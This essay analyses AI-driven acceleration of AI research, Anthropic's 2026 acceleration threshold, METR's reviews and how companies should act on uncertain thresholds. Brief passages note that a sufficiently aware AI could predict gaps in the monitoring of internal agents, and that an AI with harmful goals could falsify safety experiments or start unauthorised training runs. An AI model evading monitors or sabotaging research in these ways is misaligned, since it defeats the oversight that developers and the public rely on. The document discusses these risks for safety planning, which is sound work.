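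In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI automating its own research soon, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an explosion in capabilities afterwards. He thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest claims that compute limits research, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later. His argument assumes that compute growth has not accelerated. If Tadepalli is right about the compute used for experiments, a form of the strict view may still hold.

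Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong data. Records from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

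This is a serious objection to forecasts based on time horizons. It applies less to the November revisions because they relied on an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Naam uses little Anthropic data, since the company has published less of it. Success rates can also understate progress if staff give AI harder tasks as it improves.

### How wide should the range be?

A forecaster who changes a date by two years has not necessarily made a mistake. Halstead's August forecast gave a 40% chance that the Automated Coder would come after January 2030 and a 20% chance that it would come after January 2035, so it allowed for a wide range of outcomes. Large revisions are a problem when the new estimate lies far outside the old range, or when successive revisions move in a predictable direction. Greenblatt's revisions went in both directions, which is an argument for a wider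 range rather than just an earlier date.

His forecast of the speedup gives a rough idea of how much wider the ranges should be. The middle of his range was a gain of about 0.22 over progress without AI, while METR's figures imply 0.7, about three times as much. If forecasts of the gain are typically off by a factor of three in either direction, someone who now estimates a speedup of 1.7 should allow for one between about 1.2 and 3.1. A single miss can't establish the typical error, but nobody in early 2026 had good enough evidence to justify a range as narrow as 1.15 to 1.3.

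The current spread of opinion among forecasters understates the uncertainty, because many of them know each other and revised their views after reading the same report, from which Anthropic had removed most of the important evidence. If METR is wrong about the doubling, or about AI's share of it, their forecasts will share the error.

The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of evidence should, on average, make its forecast dates less uncertain. But it said the range could widen if progress turned out slower than expected, because the remaining possibilities would then spread over many more years.

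## What happened when Anthropic reached its own threshold?

Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the acceleration threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February it had rated the risk from automated research as very low, and in August it had reported that progress was still less than twice as fast as before. No published estimate was clearly above the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision partly on forecasts it has not released.

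### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher and so could not automate AI research. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, and concluded that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research of any kind. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

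METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion in May but found the evidence for it inadequate. The most important question in the survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, all would have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked like unanimous evidence that the model was safe.

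Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but only four of the five had moved to the lowest answer, and the other had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

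The wording may have had a similar effect. Employees read at the start that the survey would help Anthropic rule the threshold in or out, and in the key table they answered questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an option for chances below 1%.

METR also thought Anthropic was wrong to treat full automation as the only danger. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. If choosing the direction were a fifth of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, researcher uplift would be 5 by Amdahl's law, even though the AI could not replace a researcher. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify the assumption that AI research would become dangerous before, say, automated weapons research did.

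METR based its judgment that the risk was very low mostly on evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. A company can't wait for that kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. METR suggested that Anthropic also report earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

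### "Less than a factor of 2"

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the next risk report came out in August and covered events up to 15 July. The current wording of the threshold had taken effect a week before 15 July, so Anthropic had to judge whether its models could replace its whole research staff and whether its rate of progress had doubled.

Anthropic used CoBench to test whether its models could replace its researchers. In CoBench, a model looks for the root cause of problems that the company has already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Of the rest, its unreleased Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3%. Anthropic thought a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

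Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than the newer Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had removed the problems Mythos Preview was best at. Differences of a few points on this test may therefore mean little. Model 2 was well ahead on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capabilities index, a lead equal to little more than a month of progress at the old rate.

Anthropic said its leading indicators pointed to progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come mostly from causes other than its models, but believed the models had since become a key factor in keeping the pace up. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release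 stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

Anthropic also looked at other fields this time. One person it interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%, and people in biotechnology had seen little effect so far because of physical bottlenecks. These few interviews are weak evidence, but they fit the assumption that AI research would speed up first.

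METR later reviewed this part of the report with access to the unredacted version. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version understated what was happening. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" was true, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a 1.97-fold acceleration means 76-fold growth and a twofold acceleration means 81-fold growth. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. They may have been right if AI had caused only a modest part of the acceleration, since the policy's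 threshold also depends on the cause.

In August, Anthropic described the threshold as a potential early warning. It was most worried about a feedback loop in which effective compute would grow between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If ordinary growth is ninefold a year, thousandfold growth is only about 3.1 times the ordinary pace on a logarithmic scale. A company at the threshold is already moving at twice the ordinary pace, so the warning may not come very early. In November, METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic was already close to three times the ordinary pace.

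Anthropic gave two more estimates that autumn in its system cards. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Both numbers are below the 1.97 that METR had derived for July, but they don't show that progress slowed, because 1.5 is only a lower bound and the Haiku figure left out the newest internal models.

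### "May imminently meet"

In the same months, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. American companies can be liable to investors if they leave an important risk out of a prospectus, so they have a strong reason to disclose such risks. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

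Zinner compared the versions and found that Anthropic had amended this passage on 2 November. In the new version, Anthropic acknowledged that it had missed an acceleration in this way before, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that this assessment concerned future models, and that Anthropic had not found any current model that exceeded the threshold. Anthropic also said that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its next generations without meaningful human oversight, and that it might change its policy to preserve human control.

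METR published its assessment three days later. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who credited the investigation to her colleagues, compared their findings with Anthropic's policy. According to thezvi, she wrote that the company appeared to have already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### Does 1.9 count as a doubling?

METR measured a pace of 1.9 times the old rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI therefore added 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

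The progress speedup, as defined at the start, is the pace with AI divided by the pace without it. Without AI, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times its old rate, so the speedup is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. This is lower than 1.72 because the other causes raise the pace without AI above the old rate.

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on which of these figures the policy requires. The last column of the table shows the overall acceleration Anthropic would need if AI's share stayed at 80%.

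| What has to double | METR's estimate | Overall acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| The overall pace, with AI a substantial cause | 1.9 | 2 |
| The old pace plus AI's contribution | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| The pace compared with what Anthropic would now manage without AI | 1.61 | 2.67 |

The current policy fits the first row best if the baseline is a projection of the old trend, because AI only has to be a plausible cause of a "substantial part" of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial. Cotra's conclusion follows most easily from this reading and METR's overall judgement that the pace had roughly doubled. The August report described the threshold as a doubling "attributable to automation of AI R&D", which is closer to the second row. The third row applies if Anthropic estimates how fast it would be progressing today without AI but with all its new staff and chips.

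All the values in the last column lie inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone could therefore accept every number in METR's report, settle on one reading of the policy, and still not know whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The baseline could also be higher than any of these rows assumes, because it can be the fastest pace Anthropic has kept up for three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic said in August that the speedup in 2025 came mostly from causes other than AI. If those causes kept the pace at 1.4 times the old rate for three generations, the threshold would be 2.8 times the old rate.

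Still greater acceleration must also seem likely. METR found a "significant risk" of it, but a significant risk is not necessarily a likely outcome.

### The decision of 10 November

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and said in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also said the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

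The next day, in the second amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. As Zinner points out, the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is going, so they don't contradict each other.

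The policy allows this, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. A forecast can also resolve the disagreement over wording. If Anthropic expects its pace to reach 2.7 times the old rate and AI's share to stay at 80%, it will cross the threshold on all three readings in the table. Forecasts are also more timely, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old.

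Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts. The filing did not say which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts for a future model but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details could help other developers go faster. That is a reason to withhold the methods, but Anthropic could probably publish the rate it expects, and how uncertain that estimate is, without revealing the methods.

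McCandlish also said in his 5 November post, which ETV Bharat reproduced, that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy and what new safety steps it was taking. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold.

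### What Anthropic had ready

Anthropic planned to complete its main protective measures by the time its models reached the threshold. It had finished one of them, the automated search for jailbreaks, a month before the decision. Anthropic had aimed to meet that goal by January 2027 and had been only moderately confident of doing so.

As of the summer, Anthropic was still far from carrying out its plan to log and check all critical AI development. In its August report, it said that AI monitors covered most of its internal coding agents, and that a stronger monitor checked a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common types of agent. Researchers then read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reported that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company by August.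 The monitors can reduce how much people need to read, but they also filter out some real problems, and Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently aware AI could predict some of the gaps in coverage.

thezvi judged in August that Anthropic was not close to completing all its planned measures, and that they would not be enough even if it did. After the November decision, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours called on Anthropic to do what it had said it would do, including building security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers. Strictly, the policy promises ambitious research projects aimed at such security, which might fail, so Anthropic could keep its promise without being able to stop those hackers.

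### A six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced new measures on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic moved the start of the main training run for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

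Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists other changes. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using major new training methods, it was also checking whether they were safe and whether it could still monitor the resulting models.

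Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and described it as a proactive step. It is less clear whether the threshold decision contributed. Anthropic's policy probably did not require a delay. The company promised to slow down without its competitors only if it had a clear lead, and Amodei noted that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

The delay gives Anthropic time for security work but slows its overall pace only slightly. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving twice as fast as before would still average about 1.8 times its old pace over the year. Progress won't stop, because smaller-scale research is continuing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

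Anthropic is also trying out a measure that acts directly on the feedback loop, a 14-day wait between training a model and using it to make AI more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, capabilities researchers would have to use the previous model for about two weeks in every six, which might slow them only slightly if the two models are similar.

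Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. At its recent rate, Anthropic might finish one or two more models in that time. But his proposal covers only models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and Anthropic had described Model 2 as only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5. A company that improves its models in small steps like this might never have to wait, unless the law also counted the total gain over several models.

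## How sure should a company be before it acts on a threshold?

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, but every estimate of that pace is a range. In August, the company's private figures implied a pace 1.97 times the earlier one, just under the threshold. If the true figure could easily have been 1.5 or 2.5, the chance that the pace had already doubled was close to 50%. A single number doesn't settle what a company should do in that position, so the policy also has to specify how probable a crossing must be before the company acts, and who has to supply the evidence.

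### From a range to a probability

METR attached no probability to its range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so estimating the chance of crossing a threshold requires some assumptions. Suppose the median is 2, METR's central figure, and the range is an 80% interval, with roughly a 10% chance each of a value below 1.3 or above 3. Suppose also that the estimate is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the pace follows a bell curve. This suits a ratio because the pace is then as likely to be below half the median as above double it.

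The logarithm then has a standard deviation of about 0.33, and the chance that the pace exceeds a threshold T is

Φ(ln(median ÷ T) ÷ 0.33)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The second row of the table keeps the same spread but moves the median to 1.4, the figure that METR got when it included all developers' models.

| Median estimate | Chance of exceeding 1.5 | Chance of exceeding 2 | Chance of exceeding 3 |
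|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 50% | 11% |
| 1.4 | 42% | 14% | 1% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and neither METR nor Anthropic has published them. They depend on how much probability METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is meant to cover. With a median of 1.4, the chance that the pace had doubled would be 5% if the range were a 95% interval and 28% if it were a 50% interval. METR could remove much of this ambiguity by attaching a probability to its range.

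How much the disputed wording of Anthropic's policy matters also depends on how sure a company must be before it acts. If AI's share stays at 80%, the three readings in the previous section require an overall acceleration of 2, 2.25 or 2.67. With a median of 2, the chances of exceeding these are 50%, 36% and 19%. A company that acts at a 10% chance would act under all three readings, while one that waits for 40% would act only under the first.

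### Who has to prove what

Suppose a policy sets a threshold of 2 and requires 95% confidence. Given the spread above, if the company has to show that it is below the threshold, its median estimate must be under about 1.2. If critics have to show that it is above the threshold, the median must be over 3.4. Between those two values, the decision depends entirely on who has the burden of proof, and all of METR's central estimates for Anthropic fall in that range.

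Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. The current version applies when the company observes or expects a doubling, but doesn't state how likely the doubling must be. It also sets one condition on AI's part in the doubling and another on the prospect of further acceleration. If these three conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 34%. If the policy did set a required probability, it would therefore also need to specify whether that probability applies to each condition or to all three together.

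Companies have accepted the burden of proving that a model is below a threshold for other dangers. Anterola and colleagues list two cases involving chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold after the company could not rule out that it had, and OpenAI applied its High level to GPT-5 as a precaution. Anthropic also tested how much its models helped experts with this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.5 raised their scores 1.97-fold, just short of a preset warning level of 2. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 meant as little there as it does for acceleration.

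One argument for putting the burden of proof on the company is that it has the evidence. For its review of the February risk report, METR needed unpublished documents, including results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. If outsiders have to prove that a company has crossed a threshold, the company can weaken their case by withholding data, but it has a reason to share the data if it must prove that it hasn't crossed.

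But a company may be unable to prove a claim that is true. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A strict burden of proof could have forced Anthropic to add protections against a danger that METR thought very unlikely. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the protections are and what harm they might prevent.

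### Weighing the two mistakes

A company can make two mistakes at a threshold. It can act when it has not crossed, which is a false alarm, or fail to act when it has. Let F be the cost of a false alarm. Let M be the net loss from a missed crossing, meaning the damage that acting would have prevented minus what acting would have cost. If p is the chance of a crossing, acting is better on average when

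p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose protective measures cost $1 million and would prevent $10 million in damage if the company had crossed the threshold. A false alarm then loses $1 million, while missing a real crossing loses a net $9 million, which is the damage minus the money saved on protection. The company should therefore act once the chance that it has crossed reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. At exactly 10%, acting breaks even on average, because ten such decisions would produce nine false alarms, which cost $9 million in total, and catch one real crossing, which saves a net $9 million.

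Given how bad each mistake is, the company should act even if its median estimate is only 1.4, because the chance of a doubling is then 14%. Waiting until the median reaches 2 means waiting until that chance is 50%, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Anterola and colleagues propose something close to a 10% trigger for biological risk. It would apply when the 90th percentile of simulated results is above the danger level, meaning at least a tenth of the simulations exceed that level. They found that nobody yet has the data to run this test. For AI research, they compare a single measured rate with a threshold and don't require a probability.

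The right probability also depends on how well a measure works. If the measures in the example would prevent only half the damage, the net loss from not using them falls to 4 and the company should wait for a 20% chance. When a measure costs the same whether or not it turns out to be needed, the rule simplifies to its cost divided by the damage it would prevent. A company can therefore act on different measures at different probabilities, as in this table of invented costs:

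| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented after a crossing | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of AI agents | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Stronger security | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Delay to the next training run | 3 | 8 | 38% |

At a 14% chance the company would only add monitoring, and at 50% it would take all three measures. The table treats each measure separately. Once one is in place, the others have less damage left to prevent, so the company should be somewhat surer before adding them.

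### Why people disagree about the costs

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They would like companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, they recommend that companies base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds and use risk estimates only as one input. The cost rule above needs the same caution, since it is a simple risk estimate and nobody has measured the damage from missing a crossing.

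Estimates of the danger differ widely. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if companies go at full speed from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates concern different events and periods, but they show how much the certainty required by the cost rule could change. If the preventable damage of 10 in the example corresponds to a 75% danger, a 25% danger corresponds to damage of 3.3, and the company should act when it is 30% sure instead of 10%. With a 10% danger, it should act when it is 75% sure.

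People also disagree about how much harm a false alarm would do. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. How much that loss matters depends on whether the lead itself prevents catastrophe and whether rivals would slow down too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that legal limits on development would do a different kind of harm by letting the largest companies write the rules and shut out competitors.

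A company may also reason that holding back prevents little damage if a rival builds the same thing anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

A more basic problem is that the company pays for most false alarms, while the public would suffer most of the damage from a missed crossing. In the first example, a company that counted only a fifth of the damage would wait to act until the chance of a crossing was 50% instead of 10%. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still choose differently.

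Other industries have had to answer similar questions. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, regulators in many industries require operators to keep reducing risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Dutch nuclear rules are especially cautious about large accidents and require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when harm is more serious or harder to reverse. Loss of control over AI would be a strong case for such a margin, but AI companies lack the decades of operating data that help nuclear regulators estimate risks.

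### Acting before the measurement arrives

METR dated the faster growth at Anthropic to October 2025 and published its finding on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later. At twice the old pace, a company would make 26 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have grown about 117-fold over those 13 months instead of 11-fold.

Nobody could have identified the change in October 2025, since a break in a trend becomes visible only after several more models. Anthropic knew about the acceleration before the public did. But even a company that detected a doubling in the pace of progress within three months would have made six months of ordinary progress by then. About 22 weeks' worth of ordinary progress took place during METR's eleven-week investigation.

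A measured rate is out of date in another way. Anterola and colleagues call their own rate threshold backward-looking because a new model's improvement came before that model could help with research, so the measurement leaves out whatever the newest model is about to contribute.

These delays matter most when protective measures are slow to build. Suppose a company's pace is rising by 0.05 a month, its security work takes nine months, and its estimates describe the situation three months ago. To be ready when the pace reaches 2, it has to begin at a lower warning level:

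warning level = threshold − monthly rise × (months to prepare + age of the data)

The warning level is therefore 2 − 0.05 × 12, or 1.4. If the pace is rising by 0.08 a month instead, it falls to 1.04, which no existing method could distinguish from ordinary progress. The company would then have to rely on a forecast or start the work before seeing any sign of acceleration.

The cost rule can account for this with a change to p. For slow measures, p should be the chance that the company will have crossed the threshold by the time measures begun today are ready. That may be much higher than the chance that it has already crossed. A company whose estimate is 1.4 might put the chance that it has already crossed at 14%, and the chance that it will have crossed by the time the measures are ready at 60%. The company can wait for better evidence before taking a measure that needs only a day, such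 as restricting access to a model.

Forecasts of acceleration can also mislead. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was probably too low, and a company that relied on it would have prepared too late. The RAND report compares preparing under such uncertainty to military planning, where governments prepare for a war or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. It recommends tying plans to observable triggers, such as a finding that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. It also warns that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

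### Limiting both risk and delay

A regulator might want to guarantee that the danger never exceeds a fixed level, rather than rely on averages. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when this is possible if the regulator also limits how far development can fall behind schedule. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. The guarantee has to hold at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out, so the regulator also bears a burden of proof.

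Gan's example starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the regulator allows another 12 before a rival catches up, for a total of 30. Without safety research, the danger from operating the final model would be about 57 times the permitted monthly level, so it would have to be halved 5.8 times. If a company gave all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator therefore can't meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline if safety research is less than 0.57 times (17/30) as productive as the example assumes.

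That is a minimum, because the company also needs computing power to develop the model. Gan finds a workable plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The company first spends a year only on safety research. It then follows its original development path, which takes a smaller share of its computing power because its supply has grown in the meantime. Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed value, the company can use a different plan under which customers lose only 4.1%. Better evidence therefore reduces what customers lose when the company is cautious, which is a reason to fund measurement before a crossing seems likely.

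Timing matters in this model because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. The danger passes the permitted level in month 13, and a pause that begins later can't undo the breach. But a pause can also begin too early. Gan tests a 12-month pause in a variant where early safety research is less productive, its results partly lose their value, and the limit is about three times as loose. That pause works only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8.

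Slowing down can make things worse. If safety research achieves nothing, one of Gan's rules for restricting development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer before development is complete. The rule would then prevent no damage, so it wouldn't be justified even if crossing the threshold were certain. Gan's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the exact dates and percentages shouldn't guide policy. The finding that the effect of slowing down depends on safety research is harder to dismiss, because extra time reduces danger only if someone uses it well.

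### Too many alarms, or too much discretion

A fair objection to low-probability triggers is that they would cause frequent false alarms. If a company acts whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that it has crossed a threshold, it will be wrong about nine times out of ten when its estimate is near 10%. Staff may stop taking the alarms seriously, and managers may look for ways around them.

This objection is stronger against delays, which a company would have to repeat at every alarm, than against security or monitoring. If the pace keeps rising, a company that adds security or monitoring after a false alarm has usually just done so a few months before it needed to. Koessler and colleagues also suggest setting several threshold levels. Crossing a low one might only require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests with outside evaluators.

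A noisy test can still be useful to a company that acts at a low probability. The method that Ho and colleagues used to detect accelerations gave false alarms 38% of the time when progress was steady. Suppose it also catches 90% of real doublings, and the company initially estimates a 20% chance that its pace has doubled. In 100 such situations, the test would flag 18 of the 20 real doublings and about 30 of the 80 others. A flag raises the chance to about 37%, and no flag lowers it to about 4%. A company that acts at 10% should act if there is a flag and can stand down if there isn't, so the result affects its decision even though most flags are false.

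The harder problem is that a company with discretion over the probability estimate can report 9% when 11% would oblige it to act. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to have an incentive to produce low estimates, and uncertainty makes such estimates easy to defend. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi similarly complained that the 2026 rewrite of the policy rests on flexibility and "strong arguments", and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so the public has to trust the company.

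Using a single number doesn't remove this discretion. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that wanted a result below 2 could probably find a reasonable method that produced one. If the company had to state a probability, it would at least have to defend how much weight it gave the other methods.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate into parts and giving them to separate assessors, including outsiders. For acceleration, one group could estimate the pace of progress, another AI's share of it, and a third the chance that the pace will rise further. No group would know whether its answer would put the combined estimate over the threshold. The company would have to set in advance how probable a crossing must be before it acts. Otherwise, it could decide afterwards that whatever risk it had found was acceptable.

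Outside evaluators could also publish the resulting probability without revealing how a company trains its models. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but could check the evaluators' record on questions that resolve quickly, such as how far above the old trend the next model will be.

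## Should thresholds be set on acceleration or on capability?

The calculations about required certainty were based on the assumption that a company should set its threshold on the pace of progress. It could instead set one on what its models can do. The choice depends partly on which danger the company wants to detect.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two dangers. The first arises when AI does most of a company's research, because people then understand less about how the company builds and tests its models. This gives an AI system with harmful goals more chances to falsify a safety experiment or start an unauthorised training run, even if progress does not speed up. The second arises when AI makes progress much faster. Governments and safety teams may then fall behind, and a stolen model could keep improving after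 the theft. A capability threshold is the more natural trigger for protections against sabotage, and an acceleration threshold for protections against the dangers of rapid progress.

### The case for acceleration

Fast progress makes almost every other danger from AI harder to manage, because a defence against cyberattacks or biological weapons may be out of date by the time the next model arrives. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the pace directly, since nobody can yet model how automated research would lead to a particular harm. But fast progress is much less dangerous when models are weak. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its acceleration threshold in July 2026, yet agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. A threshold that can be crossed while risk is low is acceptable as an early warning, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous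 the current models are.

A company that measures the pace also doesn't have to guess which abilities matter. Anthropic guessed badly when it set a threshold on a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't call for stronger protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint prompts more tests and faster preparation of stronger protections, but doesn't automatically require those protections.

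Someone still has to choose the benchmarks in an index, and an index of coding and mathematics tests could miss a large improvement in a model's ability to choose experiments. Anterola and colleagues reply that an index can leave out important abilities and still show a change of pace. That is true only if progress on the omitted abilities speeds up too, which is doubtful for work that is hard to grade.

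A single measurement of the pace of research covers all the ways AI can help, such as writing code, generating training data, stopping failed runs early or suggesting ideas. It also covers partial automation, which METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking in its February risk report. But the measurement also includes the effects of new chips, new staff and luck, so the company has to work out AI's share. METR could only guess at that share after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

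Outsiders can sometimes check an acceleration threshold. Cotra (2026) had not seen METR's unredacted report, but concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic told investors the same four days later. Nobody outside the company could have done this with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. But Cotra relied on scores that METR had obtained from inside the company. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most research happens inside the companies.

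### The case for capability

A company can test a model before using it for research. Suppose AI currently makes progress 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a new model would raise that to 4 times. On the day the company starts using the model, measurements of past progress will still show a speedup of only 1.2 times, but an earlier test of the model's research skills might have warned the company about the increase.

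Capability thresholds rely on tests, which predict usefulness poorly. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmarks leave out vague goals, coordination between projects and slow feedback, so a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Similar gains in capability can also have very different effects. If AI does 90% of research work almost instantly and people do the rest, Amdahl's law gives a researcher uplift of 10. At 95%, the uplift is 20. A small rise in a test score could therefore double the uplift, or it could change nothing if people still have to do the task that limits the overall pace.

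A capability threshold can be set without a record of past progress or an estimate of AI's share in it, but it needs a standard of comparison, and "a junior researcher" is a vague one. It could mean someone who completes a list of assigned tasks, or someone who also learns from colleagues for six months and notices when a project has gone wrong. The standard also changes, because junior researchers now use coding agents. Chan and colleagues warn that people may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it. If every automated task is dropped from the job description, AI will never be able to do the whole job. OpenAI limits this problem by comparing its researchers with how they worked in 2024.

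Clymer and colleagues use productivity, rather than a description of a job, to define when AI has automated most of a company's research. A company reaches this level when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If halving the staff would halve their output, this happens when researcher uplift passes 2. By Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5, Anthropic would meet the definition. The definition is clear, but applying it requires an estimate of uplift, and those estimates are as disputed as estimates of the pace.

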